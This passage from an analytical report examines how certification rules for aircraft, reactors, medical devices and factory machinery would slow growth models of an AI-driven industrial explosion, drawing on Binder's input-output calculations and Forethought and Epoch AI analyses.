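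Assuming a full repeat is also pessimistic. If each later attempt repeats only a fraction *f* of the review, the expected lag is *L*(1 + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*). With even odds of approval and a repeat of one fifth, that is six years instead of ten. Some regulators let applicants correct a design during the review, as the NRC did with NuScale's reactor, instead of rejecting it at the end. The recorded lag for such a review already includes the rework, so dividing it by *p* would count the rework twice.

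### Which parts of the lag can shrink

Better tools can shorten the office work and computing in certification, such as writing compliance plans, simulating loads and checking documents. Some of this is already happening in engineering offices. *Faster and Faster* (Peters and Eppinger, 2024) studies an organisation that has automated some of its hardware engineering tasks. Faster retraining might similarly shorten the lag before a new AI system is ready. But endurance tests, ageing tests and the irradiation of reactor fuel depend on physical processes that faster computers do not speed up.

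Suppose a five-year lag consists of three years of analysis and review and two years of physical tests, and each generation of tools halves the time for analysis and review. The lag falls from 5 years to 3.5, then to 2.75, and approaches two. If design and building time fell to zero and each generation doubled output, the doubling time would also approach two years. Without the physical tests, the cycles would shrink towards zero and output in the model would become infinite within six years.

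Simulation can replace part of a physical test. For the 1,000-hour engine test, Tahera and colleagues propose running a computer model alongside the real engine. The engineers estimated they would need 28 days of measurements to build the model, seven more to calibrate it and one day to simulate the remaining 3,000 to 3,500 cycles. They could then start the redesign on day 36 instead of day 57. The simulation takes only one of those 36 days, so a faster computer would save at most a day.

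The engineers trusted this approach because the company had tested similar engines for many years. A maker of an unfamiliar machine would have less data to check its model against. Even at this company, simulation could not replace every test. Tahera and colleagues note that a model of seals may be too complex, too slow or too inaccurate.

A physical test can also compress time. The 1,000-hour test is meant to reproduce the conditions an engine meets over its whole life. It takes eight weeks because repeated heating and cooling causes the damage, so the test can leave out most of the steady running in between. Aircraft makers can likewise apply the loads of many flights to a structure on the ground without reproducing the hours of cruise.

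The FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011) describes which of these methods the agency accepts for large aircraft. Applicants should base the test loads on measurements from real flights or, where data are lacking, on cautious estimates. If growing a real fatigue crack is impractical, they can make a fine saw cut instead, provided that smaller tests show that the cut weakens the part equally. They may rely on analysis for much of the structure, supported by tests or service experience, but the FAA requires evidence from full-scale fatigue tests for structure prone to widespread fatigue damage.

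That evidence doesn't always have to be complete before approval. Under its rules, the FAA can issue a type certificate before full-scale fatigue testing ends if it has approved a plan for finishing the test. The test then continues while the first aircraft are in service and no longer adds to the certification delay.

Corrosion is harder to speed up, because it depends on time and chemistry as well as on the number of flights. The FAA guidance relies mainly on comparison with past successful practice to justify inspections for this kind of damage. The maker of a modified airframe in a familiar alloy can draw on decades of such experience, but a company building a machine from a new material has no such record and may have to wait while samples age.

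## Growth models of automated industry that include delays

Forecasters of an industrial explosion usually allow for the time it takes to build a factory. None of the models below includes a separate wait for the approval of each new design, but several contain delays that work the same way, such as construction time or the months it takes to train a new AI system. The implications for certification depend on whether a model describes an economy that copies its machines or one that improves them.

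### An economy that only copies itself

The most detailed calculation is Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which starts from official American tables of what each industry buys from every other. Binder divides the economy into 398 sectors and adds how much equipment and how many buildings each one needs and how fast they wear out. Binder then assumes that robots and computers take over all human work, with robot bodies at $30,000 each in the central case, and that technology otherwise stays the same.

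Binder next assumes that people consume nothing. Every industry's output goes into supplying other industries, replacing worn-out capital and building new capacity. The faster the economy grows, the more new capacity it has to build each year, so there is a highest rate that all industries can sustain together, called the Von Neumann growth rate. In an economy growing at that rate, construction would rise from 4.7 percent of output today to 19.5 percent, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. If plants run day and night with realistic pauses for maintenance, the rate is 0.79 per year, which doubles the economy in about ten and a half months.

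Up to this point, the model assumes that new capital starts work as soon as it is made. Binder then adds a delay between production and use for each capital good. Resources tied up for *τ* years could have grown by a factor of exp(*gτ*), so the model raises each industry's requirement for that good by roughly this factor. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, the requirement for a building that takes two years to enter use rises about fivefold. Higher requirements lower the growth rate, which in turn reduces the factor, so Binder repeats the calculation with each new rate until the rate stops changing.

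The table adds the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fuel twice as capital-intensive | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

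Costlier mining accounts for 0.09 of the fall in the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.59, and lags account for the other 0.11. Without the mining penalty, almost the same lags bring the rate down to 0.66. If structures take two years and equipment takes six months, the rate falls to 0.46, and the economy doubles in a year and a half.

Binder counts only about half of a project's construction time as lag, because builders commit materials gradually. In a six-month project, the first materials wait six months and the last hardly wait at all. A delay for approval at the end would count in full, because all of the capital would already be committed. If a finished factory stood idle for six months until an inspector passed it, the wait would reduce growth about as much as a year of construction.

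All of this is replication growth, in which the machines in year ten are the same as those in year one. Once an authority approved the first fully robotic factory, the economy would double every 1.2 years no matter how long the approval had taken, unless every copy also had to wait for approval.

### A longer lag on every machine

Binder's published figures stop at a two-year lag. The following figures, which are not Binder's, are based on a growth rate of 0.79 without a lag and a single lag of *L* years on all capital. The growth rate with the lag, *g*, then follows from the formula for continuous growth with a lag, *g* exp(*gL*) = 0.79.

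| Lag on all capital | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| One year | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| Five years | 0.24 | 2.9 years |

The shortcut gives growth rates close to those from Binder's 398-sector model. With a three-month lag on everything, the shortcut gives 0.67 and Binder's model gives 0.66. With a six-month lag, the rates are 0.59 and 0.58.

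This calculation is still not a forecast. A five-year wait for every machine and building would be far stricter than type certification, which covers all copies of a design, and most factory equipment needs no state approval. The calculation also leaves out consumption and costlier mining, and it gives the growth rate only after the economy has reorganised around heavy industry, which takes time. In Binder's model of that transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

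Subject to those limits, the five-year row shows that a five-year wait for every machine slows an industrial explosion a great deal, but the economy still doubles in about three years. Physical output today doubles every few decades.

### Better production methods raise the cost of waiting

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets production methods change, but only to ones that exist today or existed in the past. Binder removes offices and drivers' cabs because robots don't need them, switches to cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and brings back older techniques that used more labour and less capital. These changes raise the central estimate for the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 per year, a doubling every four to eight months.

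Binder uses the same one-sector equation to show that lags reduce growth by a larger proportion at these speeds. If better methods raise the no-lag growth rate from 0.79 to 2 per year, an economy without a lag doubles two and a half times as fast. With a five-year lag on all capital, the same improvement shortens the doubling time only from 2.9 years to 2.0.

Binder's fastest scenarios remove all regulatory and administrative time. They also cut physical steps to the shortest demonstrated durations, down to limits such as the time concrete takes to harden. They exclude the years-long backlogs for aircraft, turbines and transformers because these are queues, which is fair in a model where industries can expand to meet demand. Because the scenarios simply assume that regulatory time is removed, their results can't be evidence that regulation would have little effect.

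Binder mentions certification in one place, listing the need for FAA approval among the reasons why aircraft cannot easily become cheaper and less durable. The same reasoning applies to any machine whose design needs approval, since a lighter version with a shorter life is a new design. But in this model the redesign happens only once, so even a long review would be a one-time delay. The economy could keep copying its old machines during the review and then switch to the faster rate.

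The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for new technology and looks for the fastest way to expand the energy supply. Binder designs a solar grid to last one year instead of the usual 25, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission. In about ten days, it would generate as much energy as was used to make it. Once the factories that build the grid are included, the energy supply could double every 13 days at best, or every 16 if processing materials and building factories take time. At that pace, a delay of a few days at each step of the supply chain matters more than the manufacturing itself.

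This part of the series also shows that rapid growth favours technologies with short waits. In the first part, which does not yet include lags, an electrified economy grows slightly faster on nuclear power than on solar with batteries, at 0.50 per year against 0.45. In the fourth, Binder sets nuclear fission aside, mainly because large plants take so long to build. A long certification lag for reactors would then hardly affect the growth of an economy that had already chosen solar panels, but a similar lag would matter much more for a machine with no good substitute.

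### When growth speeds up through learning

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimate that fully automated robot production would at first double about once a year. One of their two methods compares the annual output of American manufacturing with the physical capital it uses. The output is worth about half as much as the capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and better management by AI could cut this by a factor of two to four. The other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but doubling that fast would require building new factories within weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would also make robots cheaper to build.

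Their estimate therefore includes construction time as a judgement about costs, not as an explicit lag. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) goes further and considers the case where factory construction is not a bottleneck. In that case, the number of robots could double within months if they paid for their own expansion. The argument for setting construction aside is that economic and military pressure would push builders to work much faster, with robots on site around the clock. These reasons don't apply directly to a review by an outside authority.

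Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate, because robots would multiply twice as fast if they were twice as easy to make. To estimate how soon, they use experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it an industry has made. For the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. They conclude that, across a range of sectors, the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

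This is improvement growth, so certification can slow it. Experience curves don't show by how much, because they measure progress against production, not time. Some of the savings come from changes to the product itself, but others come from workers and managers learning to make the same product more efficiently, which may need no new design approval.

In an extreme case, all of the savings come from new robot designs. The stock of robots starts by doubling once a year, and each time it grows eightfold, engineers finish a design that is twice as easy to build. Without approvals, the doubling time falls to six months after year three and to three months after year four and a half, and the stock in the model becomes infinite in year six. If every new design must wait a year for approval while the approved robots keep copying themselves, the stock has grown 256-fold by year six. With a five-year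 wait, it has grown 64-fold by then, because it keeps doubling once a year until the first improved design arrives in year eight.

Copying continues during the delay, so the delay limits only the acceleration of growth. In this model, engineers also work on the next design without waiting for approval of the last.

### Delays in the loops that improve AI

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own improvement, each with a different delay. AI could write better software, which helps only after developers have trained a new system, which took about three months when the paper appeared. It could design better chips, which manufacturers need months to bring into their factories and many more months to produce in quantity. Or it could run robots that build more chip factories, which takes years.

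Each round of improvement has to pass through all of these delays again. According to the paper, progress will likely begin in the software loop, which has the shortest delay, and then move to the other loops. Developers would also try to shorten the delays, for example by finding faster ways to build factories.

In the paper, progress accelerates if doubling the effort put into a loop more than doubles its output. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think this is about 50 percent likely for software alone and about 90 percent likely for all three loops together, leaving aside "human bottlenecks" such as regulation. This test does not depend on delay. A loop with a long delay can still accelerate, as the robots in the earlier example do, but each round takes at least as long as the delay.

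A delay slows progress less if progress itself shortens the delay. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this effect for the training of new models. In its central estimate, AI software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If developers must also retrain their systems, they need a sixth doubling, which they use to train an equally capable system in half the time. Acceleration then takes about 20 percent longer. In a much faster scenario, where one doubling would be enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two.

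Doubling the pace of new models takes more software progress if the delay cannot shrink. Suppose a new model takes a year, with nine months of research followed by three months of training. If training time also halves, researchers have to work twice as fast to double the pace, which takes six software doublings. If training stays at three months, research has to fall from nine months to three, so researchers have to work three times as fast, which takes about eight software doublings. The pace could never quadruple, because training alone would take up the whole three-month cycle.

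A certification lag could resemble either case, depending on how much of it is work that better tools can speed up. Developers can use better software to shorten training runs, but a robot maker cannot shorten a review by building a better robot.

Forethought also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over AI research while a training run still lasts 100 days. In one case, AI capability becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining and after about 16 with it. If the first run lasts 30 days, the time with retraining falls to 10 months. The slowdown is much larger than 20 percent because the simulation starts with long training runs when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, whereas the estimate of six doublings assumes that developers have been shortening their runs all along.

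Some of the slowdown in the simulation occurs because retraining takes half of the computing power away from research, which would slow research even if nobody had to wait. Because training is continuous, new work starts to improve the system immediately, if only slightly, so there is no minimum wait and capability can still become infinite in finite time.

For industry, how suddenly automation starts may matter more than the exact figures. If automation arrives over many years, regulators have time to adapt their tests and hire staff, but if robots become able to build robots within a year or two, the first improved designs will go through review procedures written for much slower industries.

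### Delays that lengthen as projects grow

The computing power behind AI may instead face delays that get longer as it grows. As noted earlier, Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in computing adds a year of lead time. It based this estimate on the steps that a company has to complete at each scale. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years. A new factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five, partly because of permits and other preparation before construction.

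These lead times slow growth only because investors wait for a product to reach customers and earn a return before they spend ten times as much on the next step. If they committed all the money at the start, a long lead time would delay the result only once. Epoch AI thinks they won't do this, because the sums are enormous and the returns uncertain.

A delay that lengthens with scale slows growth more than a fixed delay. If each tenfold increase took one year, computing power would grow 10,000-fold in four years. If the first took one year, the second two, the third three and the fourth four, the same growth would take ten years, and each further tenfold increase would take longer still. Certification could have this effect if each generation of machines were larger or more complex than the last and needed longer tests.

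Epoch AI acknowledges several ways to reduce these delays. Better benchmarks could let investors judge a system before customers use it. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while similar projects typically take around two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money to build, so that the wait for permits overlaps with the wait for funding. This may save a lot of time, since American federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Epoch AI still expects lead times to slow growth.

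Building and installing individual machines can also remain slow when AI does all the engineering. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* considers the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, in a world with AI engineers but no humanoid robots. ASML makes about 65 of these machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation in the customer's factory.

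That is much longer than Binder's average equipment lag of one month. But electronics makes up only about 6 percent of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, so a long lag there would lower overall growth by much less than the same lag on all equipment, if chipmakers ordered their machines early enough. Chipmakers can order early when the next machine is a copy of the last, but this is riskier when the machine is a new, untested design.

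### Regulation and permissive countries

Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but doubts that it could prevent an industrial explosion, because an automated economy could start almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would be built in another, and if the whole United States banned them, China might still allow them. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years before another would have four times its production.

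Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that China and the Gulf states will play a larger part in growth that depends on building chip factories, partly because their rules are more permissive. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also from Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

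The argument is fairly strong for replication growth. A country with raw materials, machine tools and a design that its own authorities accept can keep copying its factories whatever the rules elsewhere. But Binder's growth rate is for a closed economy with all 398 sectors of American industry, and a small permissive state would have to build most of those sectors or import their products.

Improvement growth requires more from a permissive country, which has to develop each new generation itself or obtain every new part without waiting for a slower authority abroad.

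Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, which introduces a 2026 interview with Binder, describes his result as roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". Binder's published calculations support this only for some kinds of regulation. A one-time approval, however long it takes, would not change the doubling time, but a one-year wait for every machine and building would lengthen it to about 1.4 years in the one-sector version, before accounting for consumption and costlier mining. The calculations do not cover rules that slow improvement. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, replies that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion to be possible but says very little about how likely it is. That seems right for regulation, since input-output tables don't show how long an authority would take to approve a robot.

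Davidson and Hadshar leave regulation out of their estimates in a different way. They put the fastest doubling time for robots at days or weeks, based on how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply, and note that human bottlenecks might keep growth slower. The size of the slowdown depends on how often the bottleneck recurs. Going from one doubling a year to one every six days takes six improvements that each double the growth rate. If an authority delays only the first robots by five years, everything after them arrives five years late. If engineers need each approved generation before they can develop the next, and every generation waits five years, the six approvals alone take 30 years. Three improvements that each quadrupled the growth rate would cut that to 15 years.

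## Rules that decide whether an improved design needs new approval

A robot improved six times must wait for approval six times only if the law treats each improved version as a new design. American law instead sorts changes to aircraft and reactors by how far they depart from what the regulator has already checked, so approval can take years for some improvements, while others can be made without waiting.

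### Changes to an aircraft

In the US, a company that alters an aircraft, engine or propeller must apply for a new type certificate if the FAA finds the change in design, power, thrust or weight so extensive that the agency would have to investigate nearly the whole product again (section 21.19, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, as of 5 June 2026). The test depends on how much checking a change requires, regardless of how much it improves the product. An engine part that lasts twice as long might pass as a small change, while a new wing layout that barely saves fuel could need a new certificate.

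Less extensive changes need only an addition to the existing approval. eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, current to 17 August 2026, defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Before sending the FAA any data, a manufacturer may get a minor change approved by a method the agency accepts. Every other change is major, and the applicant must supply data showing that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules.

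Safety rules also change between one model and the next. Section 21.101, the changed product rule, determines which version an improved model must meet. When the FAA (2000) adopted the rule, it cited a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes. If every improved model only had to meet the rules that applied to its original certificate, an aircraft could stay in production for decades without meeting newer standards.

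By default, a changed design must meet the edition of the rules in force when the company applies to make the change. The company can use an earlier edition if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. It can also do so for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect, and for parts where meeting the newer rule would be impractical or would add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if it departs from the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA also considers each change together with the relevant earlier ones, so that a company cannot avoid the newer rules by dividing a large redesign into small steps.

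According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the purpose of reviewing even a significant change is to evaluate the change and its effect on the product, not to certify the entire product again. But a feature so novel that the current rules don't cover it must also meet special conditions.

Delays in approval can create more work because the applicant may have to meet newer rules. An application to change a large airliner is valid for five years, compared with three for most other products. If a company applies to change a large airliner in 2026 but doesn't win approval until 2033, it must choose a new application date no earlier than 2028 and meet the rules in force on that date.

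These rules give manufacturers a reason to improve old designs instead of starting new ones. The midpoints of the FAA's estimates of certification time are about seven years for a new type and four for an amended certificate. If each also requires two years of other work, a company that gains 20 percent from each amended model would need to gain 31 percent from each new type to improve as fast. A new type also takes longer to design, which raises the required gain further. Certification may therefore slow improvement partly by making the gains in each generation smaller, which measurements of the delay alone would not show.

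The American statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*, sets out separate approvals for a design, its production, and each aircraft built to it. A manufacturer must have its production certificate amended to add a new model. An aircraft built under that certificate qualifies for an airworthiness certificate without further proof that the design is safe, although the FAA may inspect it to check that it matches the design and is in good condition.

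### Changes to a working reactor

The operator of an American reactor has more freedom than an aircraft maker to decide whether a change needs approval. The plant's safety analysis report describes its equipment and procedures and the calculations showing that it can withstand accidents. Under section 50.59, as it stood on 9 July 2026 in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator may depart from that description without asking the NRC first if the change meets none of eight criteria and does not require new technical specifications, which are the operating limits written into the licence.

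Four of the criteria concern known risks. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either. Two more apply if the change could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result. The seventh protects the design limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. Under the last, the operator generally needs approval to replace a method of analysis described in the safety report, unless the new method gives more cautious or essentially the same results, or the NRC has already approved it for that use.

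If none of these applies, the operator records its reasoning, makes the change and sends the NRC a summary within two years. The regulator's staff call the rule a threshold for prior approval, not a test of safety (NRC (1997)). A change can therefore make a plant safer overall and still need an amendment. For example, new digital controls may be more reliable than the analogue ones they replace, but a software fault could disable several of them at once, which could not happen with the old equipment.

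This freedom depends on operators judging their own changes correctly. In 1995 the NRC recognised that the operator of Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had refuelled it in a way its safety analysis did not cover. Questions about the case led the agency to review the whole process.

The eighth criterion matters most if better simulation is to speed up engineering. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports the NRC's view that current rules can require an amendment simply because a better tool differs from the method in the safety report. In July 2026 the agency proposed to let operators change such methods themselves if they follow an approved programme for checking models and estimating their errors. The agency would then review the checking process instead of each new model, so improvements in simulation would face a one-time delay instead of a recurring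 one.

The same proposal would let operators use calculated accident probabilities to show that an increase in risk is minimal. The comment period ran to 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The eight criteria remain in force until the NRC adopts the final rule, which is planned for 29 December 2026 according to a July timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

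Part 53, a newer and voluntary alternative to the older licensing routes, gives operators somewhat more freedom to change a plant without new approval. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* gives 29 April 2026 as the date it took effect. Its change rule, in the May 2026 text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, relies more on fixed limits. The operator checks, among other things, whether any sequence of events would become newly significant for risk and whether the plant's total risk would exceed its target. This allows more change at a plant whose risk starts far below the target. The rule still forbids more than a minimal rise in the consequences of the accidents that the plant's safety equipment must withstand. An operator may switch to a new method for analysing those accidents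 if an NRC-endorsed industry code permits it.

### What a certified reactor design settles

Sections 50.59 and 53.1550 help an owner improve a plant that already has a licence. A company that wants to sell the same reactor many times relies on approval of a standard design. Part 53 defines a standard design as one that others can use for several units or sites "without reopening or repeating the review" (eCFR, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026, current to 20 July).

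The strongest form of approval is a design certification, which the Commission itself issues through rulemaking. Under Part 53, a certification lasts 40 years (eCFR, *Duration of certification*). POWER reports that design certifications generally now last 40 years, so the 15-year term in the NRC's older description is out of date. The NRC staff can also issue a less formal standard design approval. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency wants to remove the expiry date from these approvals.

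Certification also limits what the regulator can reopen. The Part 53 text in CustomsMobile's *Finality of standard design certifications* bars the NRC from imposing new requirements on a certified design except on listed grounds, such as protecting public health or correcting a failure to meet the rules in force at certification. A company planning a later plant can cite the certification rather than settle those questions again.

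Each new site still needs its own licence. The applicant can seek a combined licence or follow the older route, a construction permit and then an operating licence. Either way, it must show that local earthquakes, floods and weather fall within the conditions the design assumes. It also needs an environmental review, security arrangements, emergency plans and a qualified operator. Under a combined licence, the NRC must find that the finished plant meets the acceptance criteria in the licence before the operator may run it. An early site permit can settle many questions about a location before the applicant chooses a reactor.

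A certification is less helpful for improvements. The rule that certifies the AP1000, a large reactor from the American company Westinghouse, divides the design description into a core, called Tier 1, and a more detailed Tier 2 (FindLaw carries the text). A plant owner can make many Tier 2 changes after an evaluation like the one in section 50.59, but a departure from Tier 1 needs an exemption. POWER reports that the NRC reviewed the two AP1000 reactors built at Vogtle in Georgia and concluded that some of their Tier 1 change requests may not have mattered for safety. The July proposal would allow some departures from Tier 1 without an exemption.

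Factory production could reduce the repeated work further. A manufacturing licence approves a final design and the process for making it, so one licence can cover many reactors. The NRC proposes to extend the maximum term from 15 to 40 years, but POWER notes that the agency has not yet issued any such licence.

Several of these reforms help copies more than new designs. In November 2026 the NRC limited its independent advisory committee on reactor safety to reviewing novel designs and other safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The tenth copy of a reactor would then skip a review that the first reactor of the next generation still needs. This is a sensible use of experts' time, and it speeds up replication growth more than improvement growth.

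### Approving future changes in advance

Medical device law allows a regulator to approve some changes before anyone has made them. Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to do this in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may later make the changes in it without a new application, even if they would otherwise need one.

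The FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices with AI software asks for three parts in a manufacturer's plan for modifying a device. The first describes the intended modifications, which should be specific and few enough to review. The second is a protocol for each modification, in which the manufacturer explains which data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how it will deliver the update to users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and in combination.

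For example, the maker of a program that marks possible tumours on lung scans may expect hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan therefore provides for retraining the program on images from those scanners and sets the minimum share of tumours that each new version must find. Only versions that meet this minimum can go to hospitals under the plan, and they can go at once. If the maker later discovers that the program can also predict heart disease from the same scans, that use falls outside the plan, because the FDA has not seen a test for it or weighed the harm of a wrong prediction. Adding that use to the plan would generally also require a new submission.

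The same reasoning excludes most unforeseen improvements from a change control plan, because the FDA can judge a protocol only if it knows what kind of change the protocol is meant to test. Section 50.59, by contrast, lets an operator make a change that nobody predicted, provided that its effects on safety are small. A change control plan can cover larger changes if the manufacturer described them in advance.

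In the earlier example, each generation took two years of work and five years of review. If a plan of this kind let one review also cover the next three generations, four generations would take 13 years instead of 28. Output would then double every three and a quarter years on average, provided that each generation still doubled it. But improvements that engineers can specify years ahead are probably smaller than that. If each of the four generations gained only 20 percent, output would take about 12 years to double, compared with seven years without the plan. Each would need to gain about 38 percent to match the seven-year doubling time.

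Makers of physical machines could use such plans where performance varies along a known scale. A robot company might ask for approval of a range of arm lengths and motor powers, and list the tests it would run on each new combination, but a new kind of joint would still need a review.

### Using machines before approval

The law lets engineers experiment with a machine before its design has full approval. The FAA issues experimental certificates for research and development and for flights that gather evidence for certification. The applicant must explain the purpose and location of the flights, but does not have to show that the design meets the standards for a type certificate. The operator may not carry people or cargo for payment, and must normally avoid densely populated areas.

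A well-funded company can therefore start the next generation on schedule, while one that depends on sales of its last model may have to wait until that model is certified.

Reactors are harder to treat as prototypes, because even a small one needs a safety authorisation before it runs. For research reactors, the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation that safety and security allow. Once a research reactor is licensed, section 50.59 lets the operator run experiments that the safety report does not describe, within the same eight criteria, so the reactor can test many new fuels and materials on one licence.

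The Department of Energy and the Department of War, as the defence department is now called, can also authorise demonstration reactors outside the NRC's commercial licensing process. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets a company seeking a commercial licence cite the earlier authorisation and tests as evidence that its design performs its safety functions. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes the rule as the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under a 2025 presidential order. The rule was due to take effect 30 days after publication.

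The commercial design needs its own approval. The NRC's final rule requires applicants to address every change in the design, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind the earlier review. The more a company improves its reactor after the demonstration, the less of the old evidence it can use, so the shortcut works best for a commercial plant that closely copies the tested reactor.

### Ordinary factory machinery

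Most of the machines that make other machines are regulated differently from aircraft and reactors. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety mainly by placing duties on employers. An employer must guard the moving parts of a press or a lathe, and OSHA can fine one that doesn't, but the agency does not review a machine's design before use. It has no standard specific to industrial robots and applies its general rules to them.

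Electrical equipment faces a stricter requirement. Employers generally have to use equipment that a recognised testing laboratory has certified. Equipment custom-made for a particular customer is an exception. Its manufacturer can use test data to determine that it is safe, and the employer must keep that data for inspectors. A company may therefore avoid an outside review when it builds a few special machines for a single factory, but usually not when it sells thousands of a standard model.

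A required outside check can also stop a technique completely if nobody is willing to do the checking. Some presses can start each stroke automatically when a light beam senses that the worker's hands are clear. OSHA permitted this in 1988, but only if an independent body validated the installation. When the agency reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had taken on the validation, and American employers were not using the method.

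European law requires more paperwork before use but leaves most decisions to the manufacturer. Regulation 2023/1230, the EU Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and, as adopted, applies from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the risks, compile a technical file, declare that the machine meets the safety requirements and attach the CE mark. For most machinery the manufacturer does this itself, so these steps delay an improved model only for as long as the company's own engineers take to complete them. A company that builds a machine for its own use has the same duties.

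The regulation lists more dangerous kinds of machinery in two groups, one of which includes certain saws, presses and plastics-moulding machines. Makers of machines in that group can still declare conformity themselves if they follow official technical standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The entries for presses and moulding machines apply only to those that people load or unload by hand, so a fully automated version is not on the list.

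Products in the stricter group must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government. The group includes safety systems whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A robot that learned when to stop near a person could fall into this group, and the notified body would then review any later change that might affect its compliance. But the requirement covers only the safety system, so in most cases a manufacturer could avoid the outside assessment by letting the robot learn its tasks freely and using a conventional, fixed system to stop it.

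Modifying a machine after sale can also restart the process. If a factory owner makes a change the manufacturer did not plan, and it creates a new hazard that requires new guards or other significant protection, the owner takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. This often means another self-declaration.

The machines that most directly build other machines thus face some of the lightest rules. A new factory robot can start building its successor with little delay beyond its owner's own testing. Airliners and power reactors need state approval, but older approved models can also supply transport and electricity. Certifying new airliners and reactors would therefore hold back an industrial explosion mainly if growth depended on an ability that only the newest model had. Each new factory site still needs building and environmental permits, whether or not the machines inside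 have changed.

The table sets out these rules by the kind of change.

| Kind of change | Does approval recur? | Who decides | Use meanwhile to build or test a successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor aircraft change | Only a brief check | Manufacturer, by a method the FAA accepts | Yes |
| Major aircraft change | Yes, for the change and the areas it affects | FAA | Test flights on an experimental certificate, without paying customers |
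| Aircraft change needing a new type certificate | Yes, for nearly the whole product | FAA | Test flights, as above |
| Another aircraft of an approved design | Only a certificate for the individual aircraft | FAA | Yes, for test flights |
| Reactor change that meets none of the eight criteria | No | Operator, which reports it to the NRC | Yes |
| Reactor change that meets any of them | Yes, by licence amendment | NRC | The plant can run, but without the change |
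| Certified reactor design at a new site | Yes for the site, no for the design | NRC | Not the new plant, but existing plants can supply data |
| New reactor design | Yes | NRC | Yes, as a separately authorised research or demonstration reactor |
| Medical device change within an authorised plan | No, if it passes the planned tests | Manufacturer | Yes |
| Significant device change outside the plan | Yes | FDA | In studies that follow the rules for investigational devices |
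| Improved factory machine, United States | Usually no, apart from electrical certification | Employer, or a testing laboratory for electrical equipment | Yes |
| Improved factory machine, EU | Usually only a new self-declaration | Manufacturer | Yes |
| EU machine whose safety system evolves through learning | Yes, for the safety system | Notified body | In development tests and temporary laboratory research |

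## The record of aircraft

Airliners have gone through several generations under some of the strictest approval rules for any machine, so their history is a good test of whether repeated certification slows improvement. The FAA usually takes five to nine years to certify a new type and three to five to approve an amended certificate, but the gap between generations of airliners is much longer.

### Four generations of the Boeing 737

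Boeing's 737, a single-aisle jet, first carried passengers in 1968 and is still in production. Boeing has since brought out three more generations, each by amending the original type certificate. The table shows the first model of each generation to enter service.

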